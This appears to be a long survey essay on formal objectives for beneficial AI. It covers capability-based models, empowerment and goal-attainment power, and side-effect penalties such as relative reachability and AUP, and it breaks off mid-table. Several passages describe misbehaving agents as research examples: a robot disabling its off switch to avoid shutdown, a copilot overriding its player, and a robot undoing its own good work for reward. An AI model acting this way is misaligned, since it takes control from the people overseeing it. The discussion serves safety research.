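In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari build a formal model of what it takes for an AI system to benefit someone. A person chooses resources $x$ from the set $X$ available to her and a way of using them, $f$, from a set $F$. Her personal characteristics $c$ and the conditions of her society $s$ are fixed in the short run. Together these produce a list of functionings, $b = f(x; s, c)$. Her freedom is everything she could produce in this way:

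$$Q = \{\, b \in B : b = f(x; s, c) \ \text{for some}\ x \in X,\ f \in F \,\}$$

Here $B$ contains the ways of living that matter to some plausible life plan. For example, a two-storey house gives safe shelter to someone with strong legs. As her legs weaken with age, $Q$ shrinks even though she still owns the same house.

Her real freedom, $Q^*$, is the part of $Q$ that meets a minimum level of every basic capability. London and Heidari draw on Nussbaum's list of ten for these capabilities. A separate function $v$ gives each way of living a score for each of the person's own considered goals. A life is maximal if no available alternative is at least as good on every goal and better on one. Suppose three possible lives have career and family scores of 8 and 3, 5 and 7, and 4 and 6. The third is not maximal because the second scores higher on both goals. The first two are both maximal, and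 the model does not rank one above the other, so the choice is hers. The model can therefore represent people whose values have no common scale.

An interaction with an AI system is permissible only if it meets two conditions:

- **Basic minimum.** It leaves the person at least one way of living that is above every minimum, so $Q^*$ does not become empty.
- **Respect for life plans.** For every maximal life she had before, she still has an option at least as good by her own values.

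London and Heidari acknowledge that the first condition is weak, since an AI could remove nearly all of someone's options and still meet it. For anyone who is not in serious need, the assessment therefore depends mostly on the second condition, and applying that condition requires knowing what that person values.

They then distinguish a weak kind of benefit from two kinds of assistance. An interaction is weakly beneficial if it improves a person's options as judged by any passing preference, as when a smart speaker saves her from reaching for her phone. It assists her by improving her real freedom if it gives her better access to the basic capabilities, especially by lifting her above a minimum level, as software that plans supply routes after an earthquake can. It assists her by advancing her life plan if it adds something better by her considered goals and leaves her at least as well placed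 on all her previous maximal lives, as may happen when a small-business owner becomes able to build her own website. In the three-room example, UNLOCK without a ramp assists someone who wants the kitchen or the study, but it does not advance the life plan of someone who wants only the garden.

London and Heidari use the same model to describe five ways in which an AI system, or a person using one, can wrong someone:

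| Wrong | What the other party does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Restricts her choices for her own good without adequate justification | Her children install a safety monitor although she cares more about privacy |
| Coercion | Uses force or threats, without any right to, so that she chooses what they want | They threaten to stop helping her unless she accepts the monitor |
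| Deception | Controls her information so that she chooses what they want | They hide how much the monitor records |
| Exploitation | Uses her for material gain | A platform profits from her attention while her health suffers |
| Domination | Has enough power over her choices to make them serve its own goals | Someone who controls a news feed spreads misinformation to win her support |

Most of these worsen her set of maximal lives and so break the second condition, and the most serious also push her below a minimum. Exploitation fits these conditions less well, because someone may freely accept an unfair deal that leaves her better off. London and Heidari say this breaks the first condition, because affiliation includes being treated as an equal. That judgment requires a theory of fair dealing that the sets do not provide.

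London and Heidari do allow some paternalism. For example, if a man deep in conversation steps onto the downtown train when he meant to go uptown, his friend may pull him off. The friend knows what he would choose, he is missing a fact, there is no time to tell him, and being pulled off is a small burden compared with the wrong journey. All four conditions must hold, so an AI may not push Wright's frightened patient into treatment, since she already knows that it would do her good. London and Heidari expect justified cases to be rare and do not want designers to build paternalistic systems in general. Most of the acceptable examples they give are restrictions that people set up for themselves, such as software that stops them from sending messages when drunk.

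### Who writes the list

Gabriel thinks an objective account of people's interests has an advantage over an account of what it is rational to want, because people disagree less about their interests. Most people accept that health, shelter, education and relationships are part of a good life, and he notes that there is some agreement across cultures on measures based on capabilities. He would use human interests, alongside safety, as a limit on acceptable AI. They are incomplete as a full target because they do not settle whether future people and animals count, and they may leave out the value of the natural world.

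Agreement on headings still leaves the details open. Nussbaum words her list abstractly so that countries can interpret it differently, keeps it open to revision, and does not base it on any religious or metaphysical doctrine. Crocker (2008) reports in *Evaluating Functionings and Capabilities* that Nussbaum wants each government to write the list into its constitution and laws. That works less well for a company whose assistant has users in a hundred countries. The company has no legislature or court to define "adequate" shelter or education, so its staff would probably decide.

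Sen's public discussion would give the choice more legitimacy, but it is not neutral either. Jansson (2016), in *Sen's Perfectionist 'Reason To Value'*, objects that Sen treats deliberation as valuable, although that judgement did not itself come from deliberation. The economist Ingrid Robeyns takes a middle course. According to course notes from Pomona College, she worked with many collaborators in an open procedure to draw up a list for measuring gender inequality, and the list was much like Nussbaum's. This suggests that the dispute is more about who has the authority to choose the list than about what belongs on it.

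### Weighing one capability against another

In 1979 Sen called the question of how to weight different capabilities a serious problem. He later proposed that people agree on ranges of weights instead of exact ones. Suppose an assistant could arrange a woman's care in two ways. Plan A scores 6 for health and 3 for company, and plan B scores 4 and 6. If health has weight $w$ and company $1-w$, plan A is better only when $w$ is above 0.6. People who all put $w$ between 0.3 and 0.5 can therefore agree on plan B. If their range is 0.5 to 0.7, they have no common ranking, because some weights in that range favor plan A and others favor plan B.

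Sen doesn't see that as a problem, and it may not be one for an economist comparing living standards, but an assistant has to act. With one user, it can describe both plans and let her choose. If it is dividing a budget among thousands of people, it can't hand the decision back so easily, and it needs a rule that the capability approach doesn't provide. Nussbaum's thresholds help by putting the worst shortfalls first, but not when the money runs out before everyone has reached them.

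### Is it paternalist?

A list of what is good for people is open to the charge of paternalism. Nussbaum replies that the target is capability, meaning what people are able to do and be, rather than functioning, meaning what they actually do and are. The Amish, for example, believe it is wrong for them to take part in politics, so compulsory voting would violate their faith, but they can still support everyone's right to vote. Sen adds that overriding someone's desires is different from overriding her judgement of how her life is going, as with a smoker who wants a cigarette but would rather quit.

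These replies work well when an extra opportunity is free, but if the assistant spends money on a ramp, the person can reasonably complain that she would have preferred a piano. London and Heidari reduce the problem by using the list only until she reaches the minimum, and her own goals after that. Some paternalism remains below the minimum, but it is much milder than forcing her into the garden, and defenders of the approach should probably accept it.

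### Does it collapse into resources or welfare?

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued that the capability approach is not a distinct view. If the disabled man's problem is that he lacks strong legs, equality of resources can address it by counting health and strength as personal resources and compensating him for having fewer of them. If the aim is instead to make people equally able to achieve happiness or whatever else they want, the approach is equality of welfare. Richard Arneson developed this second objection, arguing that everyone has countless capabilities she will never care about, so somebody has to rank them. If they are ranked by her own preferences, the goal becomes equal opportunity for welfare.

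The resource half is weaker. A designer can call a ramp a resource, but to judge whether it is enough, she has to check whether the wheelchair user can get into the garden. Steps and hostile social norms are also obstacles that can't be described as a shortage of things the disabled person owns.

Arneson's half is harder to answer. The threshold partly answers it, because it protects the vote of someone who doesn't care about voting. Above the threshold, London and Heidari's model ranks lives by the person's own considered values, which is close to satisfying her informed preferences and brings back the difficulty of inferring those preferences from her behaviour. One could instead accept a mixed view. In *Equality of What?*, a reply to Sen with the same main title, Cohen proposed "equality of access to advantage", where advantage is broader than welfare. On that view, an AI's target would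 differ in practice from informed preferences mostly where people lack basic things or have not learned to want them.

### Could a machine measure it?

Functionings are often easier to measure than people expect. Sen preferred being "vaguely right" to being "precisely wrong", and in the 1985 Tanner Lectures he pointed out that World Bank figures on growth and income implied that India had been much richer than China in 1960, which no other account supported. Figures on how people lived were more informative. Life expectancy was 67 in China and 55 in India, and more than two-thirds of Chinese people could read, compared with about a third of Indians.

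But life expectancy and literacy are functionings. A capability also includes what someone could do but doesn't, and an assistant cannot infer that from her behaviour. It would need a causal model of her body, home and society, or have to ask her. London and Heidari's model also has no probabilities, so it cannot distinguish a door she gets through nine times in ten from one she always gets through. They say they do not currently intend anyone to automate compliance with their criteria, and they expect serious technical and ethical difficulties if someone tries.

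Conversion factors are an easier place to start. Ratti and Graves discuss a widely used American algorithm that predicted patients' health risks from their past medical spending. Spending reflects need only among people who can get care, so the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Its designers had in effect assumed that everyone had the same access. In *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, Lundgard (2020) finds a related fault across research on fair algorithms, which often treats unfairness as a problem of allocating resources and so is open to Sen's objection to Rawls.

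Ratti and Graves propose an internal audit to catch such assumptions. Developers first document how they built the system. Software then flags the passages that involve conversion factors. Ethicists or social scientists assess those passages and meet with the developers to revise the design. For a program that chooses which diabetes patients receive prepared meals, the auditors might ask whether the developers assumed that every patient has a freezer and a microwave. They might also ask whether the developers discarded badly scanned medical records, which may come disproportionately from poorly served areas.

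The United Nations has applied similar ideas to policy. In a 2019 roadmap described in *Three Kinds of AI Ethics* (Ratti, 2025), it judges AI systems by how well they fit existing development goals and human rights, with particular attention to poorer countries.

These frameworks are all for people who assess AI systems, and the capability approach has so far produced hardly any trained systems. Heitzig and Potham's objective comes closest, since they cite the approach as an inspiration and their measure can be computed. However, the measure gives weight to whatever goals a person could attain, without a list of which ones matter most. Leaving out such a list is much of why it can be computed.

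## The case for increasing people's control over their future

Empowerment also does without a list, and it leaves out goals as well. Klyubin and colleagues defined it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to the states that follow:

$$\mathfrak{E}(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S' \mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the current state, $A$ is the person's action or sequence of actions, $p(a)$ is how often she chooses each one, and $S'$ is the state a chosen number of steps later.

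In the three-room example, FETCH leaves her with 0 bits of empowerment, because she is in the kitchen whatever she does. After UNLOCK, the mutual information is highest when she chooses each room a third of the time. Someone who did not know her choice would then need $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits to learn where she ends up. Someone who did know it would still need 0.569 bits, because she sometimes takes a wrong turn. Her empowerment is the difference, about 1.02 bits. Although she goes wrong only one time in ten, this is more than a third lower than it would be with perfect signs.

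An assistant that maximizes her empowerment opens the doors in both versions of the example, because its choice doesn't depend on what it believes she wants. In the confident version, this lowers her chance of reaching the room she wants from 95 to 90 per cent.

### Why aim at control

People with very different goals benefit from many of the same things, such as staying alive, having resources and being able to move around. *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards* (Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques, 2021) bases its argument on this. An assistant that does not know what someone wants can still improve her chances of getting it by increasing the number of futures she can reach, although the one she wants may not be among them.

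An assistant that tries to increase a person's empowerment also can't help with the wrong goal by mistake, because it doesn't infer a goal. *AvE* (Du, Tiomkin and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that operates four doors, A to D. A person is heading for the room behind C, but a robot that tries to infer her goal wrongly picks B and opens only that door. A robot that tries to increase her empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A and D shut because opening them wouldn't let her reach anywhere else. She is too big to fit through A, and D leads to the same place as C.

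In its original form, empowerment also avoids the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann identified. An assistant can calculate empowerment from a model of how actions lead to states, without a theory of what the person wants or how competently she pursues it. For the same reason, designers can use one formula for every system.

The last argument is about whether an assistant should do a task for someone or help her do it herself. Du and colleagues describe someone trying to get down a hallway full of heavy objects. A robot could carry her to the far end, or it could move the objects and let her walk. Both get her there, but only clearing the path lets her stop halfway or turn back. A preference satisfier would also clear the path if it knew that she liked to walk. An assistant that maximizes empowerment would clear it without knowing this, which seems the better default when it has had no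 chance to learn her wishes.

### Measuring the spread of outcomes

Capacity is hard to compute outside small examples, because the number of possible action sequences grows exponentially with the number of steps. Du and colleagues replaced it with a simpler measure in their method, Assistance via Empowerment (AvE). The program runs several sequences of random actions from a given state and gives that state a higher score if the final states are more spread out.

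This shortcut captures only part of empowerment. Mutual information is the uncertainty about the outcome minus the uncertainty that remains once the action is known, and the shortcut ignores the second term. Suppose the assistant put the person in a lift that stopped at one of the three rooms at random. The outcomes would be as spread out as with open doors, but she would have no control over them. Du and colleagues therefore have to assume that randomness is slight and about the same in every state.

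They first tested the idea on a grid where heavy blocks trapped a simulated person, and the assistant could move the blocks. With the person in the centre, an assistant that inferred her goal from a correct list of two candidates always succeeded, and she needed 2.6 steps on average. The success rate fell to 55 per cent when the list omitted her true goal, and to 50 per cent when every square was a candidate. The assistant would sometimes push a block onto the square she wanted. She then waited beside it, which gave the assistant no new information, so both stayed stuck. An assistant that maximized empowerment always succeeded, but she took 4.8 steps because it cleared paths in general and was slower to clear the one she needed.

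The researchers then recruited 20 people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. A software copilot could override the player's controls but could not see the flags. Each person played 50 rounds with a copilot trained the ordinary way and 50 with one whose reward included a bonus for the spread of the lander's possible positions. The success rate was 17 per cent with the first copilot and 33 per cent with the second. Players also reported that the second copilot made parts of the task easier. They rated their own control at 4.7 out of 7 with the second copilot and 3.6 with the first, but this difference was not significant after a correction for the number of questions.

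The result is encouraging but narrower than it sounds. Both copilots received a reward for landing at the right site, so the study tested empowerment as a supplement to a task reward. The empowerment bonus also measured how far the lander could travel under random commands, regardless of whether they came from the player or the copilot. When Du and colleagues gave the bonus too much weight, the copilot overrode the player, who wanted to land, and hovered instead. Hovering scored well because the lander could still go almost anywhere, while landing would have left it unable to move.

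### Counting another agent's choices

Franzmeyer and colleagues wanted a helper that could learn by watching, without a simulator for trying out random actions. They proposed three measures of how much choice another agent, the "leader", has. Discrete choice is the number of states the leader might reach within $n$ steps. Entropic choice is the entropy of the leader's state after $n$ steps, which gives less weight to states the leader rarely reaches. Immediate choice is the entropy of the leader's next action, and it takes far less computation than the other two. When calculating entropic choice, they hold the helper's actions fixed, because otherwise the helper could raise the score by moving around a lot.

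When each action has only one possible result, entropic choice equals the mutual information between the leader's actions and the outcome. When results are partly random, entropic choice has the same fault as AvE's shortcut and would reward the random lift.

In one experiment, a door stayed open only while the helper stood on a switch. A helper that looked far enough ahead and gave enough weight to later steps stood on the switch, and the leader reached an apple on the other side. In another, the apple lay at the end of a dead-end passage. A helper that looked only a short way ahead but gave later steps a lot of weight blocked the entrance, because a dead end offers the leader few moves. AvE was less reliable in these tests. It opened the door at one of the three horizons the researchers tried and blocked the passage at all but the shortest.

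No single horizon made Du and colleagues' method succeed in both tests. Franzmeyer and colleagues then tried rewarding helpers for the leader's immediate choice in two harder games. In a foraging game, where two agents had to stand on different sides of an apple to pick it, a helper rewarded only for the leader's choice did about as well as one trained on the leader's own reward. In a game of tag, three such helpers protected the leader from pursuers better than helpers trained on the leader's reward. The researchers suspect this is because choice changes at every step, while the leader's reward changes mainly when a pursuer catches the leader.

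The leaders in all these tests were programs. Immediate choice also has an odd consequence when applied to people, because someone who knows exactly what she wants to do next counts as having no choice.

### Effective empowerment

*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* (Myers, Ellis and colleagues, 2024) drops the maximum from the definition of empowerment. Its version, effective empowerment, is the mutual information between a person's actions and later states when she behaves as she actually does. An assistant can estimate this from ordinary experience because it doesn't have to work out how she would act to maximize her influence.

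Suppose that after UNLOCK she chooses each room as often as the assistant expects. Her effective empowerment is then about 0.71 bits in the doubtful version and 0.16 bits in the confident version, compared with 1.02 bits of capacity in both. It would be 0 if she always chose the kitchen. Options she never uses therefore don't count, which Myers and colleagues regard as an advantage, but a decided person also scores lower on control than a fickle one.

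Their method, Empowerment via Successor Representations (ESR), estimates the quantity with a matching exercise. One neural network receives a batch of past moments, each with the state and both players' actions, and a mixed pile of later states. It learns to match each moment with the state that followed. Another learns the same task without seeing the person's action. If the first network matches better, her action must have made a difference. Once trained, the networks' scores approximate logarithms of probability ratios, and subtracting one from the other leaves, up to a constant,

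$$\log \frac{P(s^{+} \mid s, a^{H})}{P(s^{+} \mid s)}$$

where $a^H$ is the person's action and $s^+$ is a state a random number of steps later. The assistant receives this difference as its reward. In the confident version, if she chooses the study and gets there, the reward is about 3.6 bits, because an observer would hardly have expected her in the study otherwise. If she chooses the kitchen and gets there, it is only 0.07 bits. After FETCH it is always 0.

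Myers and colleagues tested ESR in Overcooked, a game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained to imitate people played the human cook.

| Kitchen layout | ESR | Reward inference | AvE | Random helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

ESR scored highest in every layout. In Coordination Ring, the ESR helper waited for the other cook to put an onion in a pot and then added one to the same pot, although another pot was nearly full. This illustrates how the method rewards a helper for supporting what the person has started, even when something else might be quicker.

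The comparison with reward inference is weaker evidence. That method never clearly beat a random helper, and in Cramped Room it did much worse, so the results count against one way of inferring rewards more than against reward inference in general. The assistant that Laidlaw and colleagues later built for Minecraft does infer a goal, and real people found it useful. ESR also has to observe the person's actions and learn by trial and error alongside them, and these experiments included no real people.

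Myers and colleagues prove a link between effective empowerment and the reward a person can expect, but only under strong assumptions about what people want. Researchers have since adopted effective empowerment because it is easier to estimate than capacity. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies it to language models, and *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* uses it to study effects on bystanders.

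### Power as the ability to reach goals

Heitzig and Potham object that bits of influence have no clear connection to getting what one wants. Their alternative, goal-attainment power, brings goals back in without asking which of them a person has. A goal is a set of states. "Being outdoors", for example, might include the garden, the balcony and the street. For each goal, the AI asks how likely she would be to reach it if she were trying to. The answer is her capability for that goal, which follows a Bellman equation:

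$$C(s,g) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } g \\ \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,C(s',g)\,] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

It is 0 if the process ends outside the goal. Capability is thus the probability that she reaches the goal, with a discount for delay. Her power combines her capabilities for all the goals she might have:

$$I(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C(s,g)^2$$

If each room is a possible goal and there is no discount, UNLOCK gives her a capability of 0.9 for all three, and her power is $\log_2(3 \times 0.81) \approx 1.28$ bits. FETCH gives her a capability of 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the others, so her power is $\log_2 1 = 0$.

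| Bits after each action | FETCH | UNLOCK | Random lift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of outcomes, if she chooses evenly | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 |
| Empowerment | 0 | 1.02 | 0 |
| Effective empowerment (confident, doubtful) | 0 | 0.16, 0.71 | 0 |
| Goal-attainment power | 0 | 1.28 | −1.58 |

The steps in the wheelchair user's garden also lower her score on this measure. If she cannot reach the garden, opening the doors gives her only $\log_2(2 \times 0.81) \approx 0.70$ bits, so a ramp would add 0.58 bits, however unlikely she is to want to go there. This is close to what the capability approach implies, except that a third cupboard of snacks could add just as many bits as a way outdoors.

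### What the axioms settle

Heitzig and Potham derive much of this from axioms. They require, among other things, that a person's capability be 0 exactly when she cannot reach the goal, and that it depend only on the capabilities she might have one step later. Their proof uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, which also underlies the usual case for maximizing utility. The proof shows that capability is some increasing function of an average, but not which function. They pick the simplest one, a discounted probability, and call the choice pragmatic.

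The formula for power follows more tightly from its axioms:

- The names of goals make no difference, a goal she cannot reach adds nothing, and changing one capability never alters how the others compare. Together with continuity, these requirements make power an increasing function of a sum with one term for each goal.
- Power rises when capability shifts from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one. Each term must therefore grow faster and faster as capability increases.
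- Discounting all capabilities equally never changes which of two situations gives her more power. The terms must then have the form $C^{\zeta}$ with $\zeta$ above 1. For example, a discount of 0.9 lowers the scores for UNLOCK and FETCH to 0.98 and −0.30, but they remain 1.28 bits apart.
- Power adds up across unrelated choices, which requires a logarithm. If she can also pick any of four radio stations, she gains exactly 2 bits.

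The second requirement is the most debatable. Heitzig and Potham illustrate it by comparing a person who can choose between two certain outcomes with one who can only choose between two coin tosses. With $\zeta = 2$, the first has 1 bit of power and the second has none. Both have 1 bit of empowerment, because an observer who saw the result could tell which coin the second person had chosen.

That seems right for the coins. But the same weight on reliability ranks the random lift far below FETCH, although someone equally likely to want any of the rooms gets what she wants a third of the time with either. With $\zeta = 1$, the two would tie. Maximizing her power would then mean maximizing her chance of success assuming every goal is equally likely, as a preference satisfier would if it knew nothing about her and never learned. Goal-attainment power is therefore closer to an assistance game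 than it first appears.

The axioms do not fix $\zeta$ at 2 either. Heitzig and Potham argue for that value by symmetry, since a person's power is $\log_2 k$ when she fully controls which of $k$ outcomes occurs and should be $-\log_2 k$ when chance does. I don't find this convincing, because elsewhere they require every state to belong to some possible goal, which rules out negative power. The three-room figures leave out the hall, so they also break that requirement.

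They also suggest a compromise in which the AI learns about her goals and weights each term by its probability. In the three-room example, the preference for reliability would make such an assistant take over, by choosing FETCH, once it was 81 per cent sure that she wanted the kitchen, whereas a preference satisfier would wait until 90 per cent.

### Where human mistakes enter

The figure of 1.02 bits depends on what counts as an action. It treats her choice of room as the action and her wrong turnings as later noise. Her action could equally be described as walking through a particular door. Each door leads to one room, so her empowerment is then the full 1.585 bits, however often she misreads the signs. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014) explain in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* that the calculation varies how an agent chooses while the channel stays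 fixed. How she actually chooses therefore doesn't affect the result. Effective empowerment is even stranger on this second description, because someone who picked doors at random would score the maximum.

Goal-attainment power is 1.28 bits on either description, because it depends on whether she gets to the study when she wants to. If clearer signs raised her success rate from 90 to 99 per cent, her power would rise to 1.56 bits, so an assistant with this target has a reason to put them up. An assistant that counted the bits between doors and rooms would have no such reason. Modelling people's mistakes can also give the AI reason to limit how many options it offers at once.

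The AI therefore needs a model of what she would do in pursuit of each possible goal. In their 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham model her behaviour as a mixture of habit, including social norms, and imperfect calculation. They also assume she expects the AI to do the worst thing it has not ruled out. They admit this assumption is unrealistic, but it gives the AI a reason to make commitments she can rely on. The 2026 version accepts any model of how people act on their goals.

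This brings back part of Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because the model of her mistakes depends on assumptions that cannot be inferred from her behaviour. Heitzig and Potham hope to derive the set of possible goals from what language models have learned about people in general. The AI would then not need to collect data on each person's wishes, but it would still lack information about how this particular person makes mistakes.

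### How far the measures agree

In *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (November 2026), Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig proved how the two ideas are related. They add a third quantity, goal revelation, which is the number of bits an observer learns about someone's goal by watching what happens. If no outcome satisfies two goals at once and all goals are equally likely beforehand, high goal-attainment power guarantees a minimum amount of goal revelation. Empowerment is always at least as large as goal revelation, so someone who can reliably reach many goals must have a good deal of empowerment. However, high empowerment does not guarantee high goal-attainment power.

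Their counterexample has four goals and a board of seven switches unrelated to them. A robot can either let a person use the switches but block her way to the goals, or freeze the switches and let her reach any goal. With the switches, she has eight options at each of three steps, seven switches or none, which makes 9 bits of empowerment. With the goals open, she can reach any of the four at any of the three steps, or reach none, which makes 13 possible histories, or 3.7 bits. A robot that maximized empowerment would therefore let her use the switches and block her from every goal.

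Goal revelation can mislead in a different way. Suppose a two-button interface gives a person what she asks for 90 per cent of the time, and someone then swaps the wires. An observer can still tell from the result which goal she was pursuing, so goal revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but she now never gets what she wants. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues conclude that only a measure of attainment can guarantee that people keep the power to reach their goals.

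They also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states to rank. Every outcome was a possible goal, so there were no useless switches, and the simulated person always chose the best action. Empowerment and goal revelation picked the same best state 58 per cent of the time. Goal revelation and the minimum guaranteed by goal-attainment power agreed 42 per cent of the time. Two unrelated rankings of 50 states would agree only 2 per cent of the time, so the paper understates the agreement by likening it to a coin flip. Still, agreement fell as the researchers added actions and outcomes, and real life has many of both.

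These environments lasted a single step, and the person in them never made a mistake, so they did not test the feature that most distinguishes goal-attainment power from empowerment. Heitzig and Potham can calculate their measure exactly only when the AI's model of the world is small. They have not yet published a way to estimate the 2026 version at scale, and they call an assessment with real people "crucially needed".

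## The case for keeping options open

Heitzig and Potham want an AI whose whole purpose is to increase what people can do. A more modest proposal is to give an AI an ordinary task, such as cleaning a room, and reduce its reward whenever it closes off possibilities.

The proposal responds to the difficulty of writing a complete objective. It is fairly easy to reward a robot for carrying a box across a room, but nobody can list everything it should leave alone on the way. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedy of holding constant everything the objective omits has the same problem. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) suggests that a general penalty on large changes might roughly substitute for such a list, because people have already arranged most environments to suit themselves. With such a penalty, the AI would not need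 a theory of what anyone wants or a list of capabilities.

### Relative reachability

*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) argues for penalizing irreversible actions rather than banning them. A ban would make a robot walk around a vase that stands on its shortest path across a room, but it would also stop a robot from making an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. Under a penalty, the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the few seconds saved by walking through the vase are not enough to offset the penalty for breaking it.

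The size of the penalty also has to depend on the damage. If every irreversible action costs the same, a robot that has broken one vase has no reason to spare the other ninety-nine. Relative reachability therefore measures how much harder the AI has made it to reach each possible state, and averages the losses:

$$d(s_t; s'_t) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{S}|}\sum_{s}\max\big(\text{Reach}(s'_t; s) - \text{Reach}(s_t; s),\; 0\big)$$

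Here $s_t$ is the current state, $|\mathcal{S}|$ is the number of possible states, and $s'_t$ is the baseline state the designers use for comparison. $\text{Reach}(x; y)$ is the expected value of $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps the AI needs to get from $x$ to $y$ by the best route. A state the AI can never reach has a reachability of 0. Because the formula takes the maximum with 0, the AI gets no credit for states that become easier to reach.

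Suppose a robot can smash vases but not mend them, and three intact vases stand on a table. Ignoring where the robot is, there are eight combinations of intact and broken vases, and at first it can reach any of them. After it breaks one vase, it can no longer reach four of them, so without discounting the penalty is 0.5. If it breaks all three, the penalty is 0.875.

But the penalty levels off quickly. With a hundred vases, it is 0.5 for breaking one and 0.999 for breaking ten, so the robot has almost no reason to spare the other ninety. This happens because every combination of broken and intact vases counts equally. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

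They also considered penalizing a loss of empowerment, but an action that made one state unreachable and another reachable could leave empowerment unchanged, and the AI would then receive no penalty for the lost option.

### Choosing a baseline

The most obvious baseline is the world as it was when the AI started. Krakovna and colleagues tested it in a simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. The robot gets a reward for reaching a particular square and can get there just as quickly without touching the sushi. But it receives a penalty if the customer eats the sushi, because it can then no longer reach any state that contains it, so the robot takes the sushi off the belt. This failure, in which an AI prevents changes that others would cause, is called interference.

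A second baseline is the world as it would have been if the AI had never acted. This removes the interference, because the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, but it can lead the robot to undo its own effects, which is called offsetting. Suppose a vase is about to fall off the end of the belt, and the robot earns a reward for lifting it to safety. In the baseline world the vase is broken. States with a broken vase now take longer to reach than they would have, so with discounting the robot keeps receiving a penalty as long as the vase is intact. It therefore collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

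The stepwise baseline is the world as it would be if the AI had skipped only its latest action. The robot is then penalized once, when it lifts the vase, and gains nothing by putting it back. To catch delayed harm, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the robot places it on the belt, the program simulates both the actual world and the baseline world forward with the AI doing nothing.

| Baseline | The world the AI is compared with | Typical failure |
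|---|---|---|
| Starting state | As it was when the AI started | Prevents changes that others cause |
| Inaction | As it would be if the AI had never acted | Undoes the good it was meant to do |
| Stepwise inaction | As it would be without the AI's latest action | Has no reason to clean up after itself |

Relative reachability with the stepwise baseline avoided both interference and offsetting, and the robot did not push a box irretrievably into a corner. These results show what the method can do when it is well tuned. For each method and grid, the researchers chose the penalty strength that scored best on a measure that included the side effects. Designers who did not already know the side effects could not tune it that way.

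### Attainable utility preservation

*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed the stepwise baseline as part of a method that protects an agent's ability to pursue goals instead of protecting particular states. In its example, designers give a factory robot a flawed reward function, then notice and correct the mistake. The correction is useless if the robot has already wrecked the equipment. Until the correction, the robot should preserve its ability to pursue the right objective, even though nobody has written that objective down yet. Wrecking the equipment would interfere with many different goals, so a robot that stays able to pursue a range of them will probably stay able to pursue the right one.

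The method is called attainable utility preservation, or AUP. The designers choose a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. For each goal $i$, $Q_i(s,a)$ is the value of action $a$ if the AI then pursues that goal as well as possible. The penalty compares this with doing nothing, written $\varnothing$:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i}\big|\,Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

The AI then maximizes its task reward $R$ minus a scaled version of the penalty:

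$$R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{Z(s)}\,\text{Penalty}(s,a)$$

The scale $Z(s)$ is usually the sum of the values $Q_i(s,\varnothing)$, so doubling all the auxiliary rewards doesn't change the penalty. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, and Turner and colleagues suggest that designers can use it to express how strongly they suspect the task reward is wrong.

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes gains in a robot's ability as well as losses, because people must be able to correct the robot. Getting better at pursuing the right objective is not a problem in itself. But suppose a robot predicts that someone will switch it off unless it disables the switch. Disabling the switch would leave it better able to achieve almost any goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

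### AUP in the three-room example

The auxiliary goals are "she is in the kitchen", "she is in the study" and "she is in the garden", each worth 1, with no discounting. We assume that with the doors open she will go to whichever room the assistant suggests, and we ignore her wrong turns, which change the figures only slightly. The first three columns give the most the assistant could achieve on each goal.

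| Action | Kitchen | Study | Garden | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAIT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| UNLOCK | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| FETCH | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The scale is 3, so the penalty for FETCH is $2\lambda/3$. Without the penalty, the confident assistant would choose FETCH, which scores 0.95 against 0.90 for opening the doors. Even a light weight of $\lambda = 0.1$ lowers the score for FETCH to about 0.88, so the assistant opens the doors instead.

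But AUP does not reward opening them. It penalizes neither WAIT nor UNLOCK, so the assistant unlocks the doors only if its task gives it a reason to. If its task were to water the plants, it could leave her in the hall indefinitely.

AUP can even discourage the assistant from helping. Suppose the study and garden doors are about to jam shut. If the assistant does nothing, the kitchen will be the only room it can get her to. FETCH now has a penalty of 0, because it leaves the same single possibility, and UNLOCK has a penalty of 2, because it adds two. Relative reachability would penalize neither action. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalizing gains can hinder an AI from making desirable changes.

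### The gridworld experiments

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five small grids, each of which let the agent misbehave in one way. It could push a crate into a corner, bump into a person, disable its off switch, put a rescued vase back on a conveyor belt, or block a pallet on its way to someone. They used 30 random auxiliary goals, each assigning every state a number between 0 and 1. They then changed one feature of the method at a time.

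| Version | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
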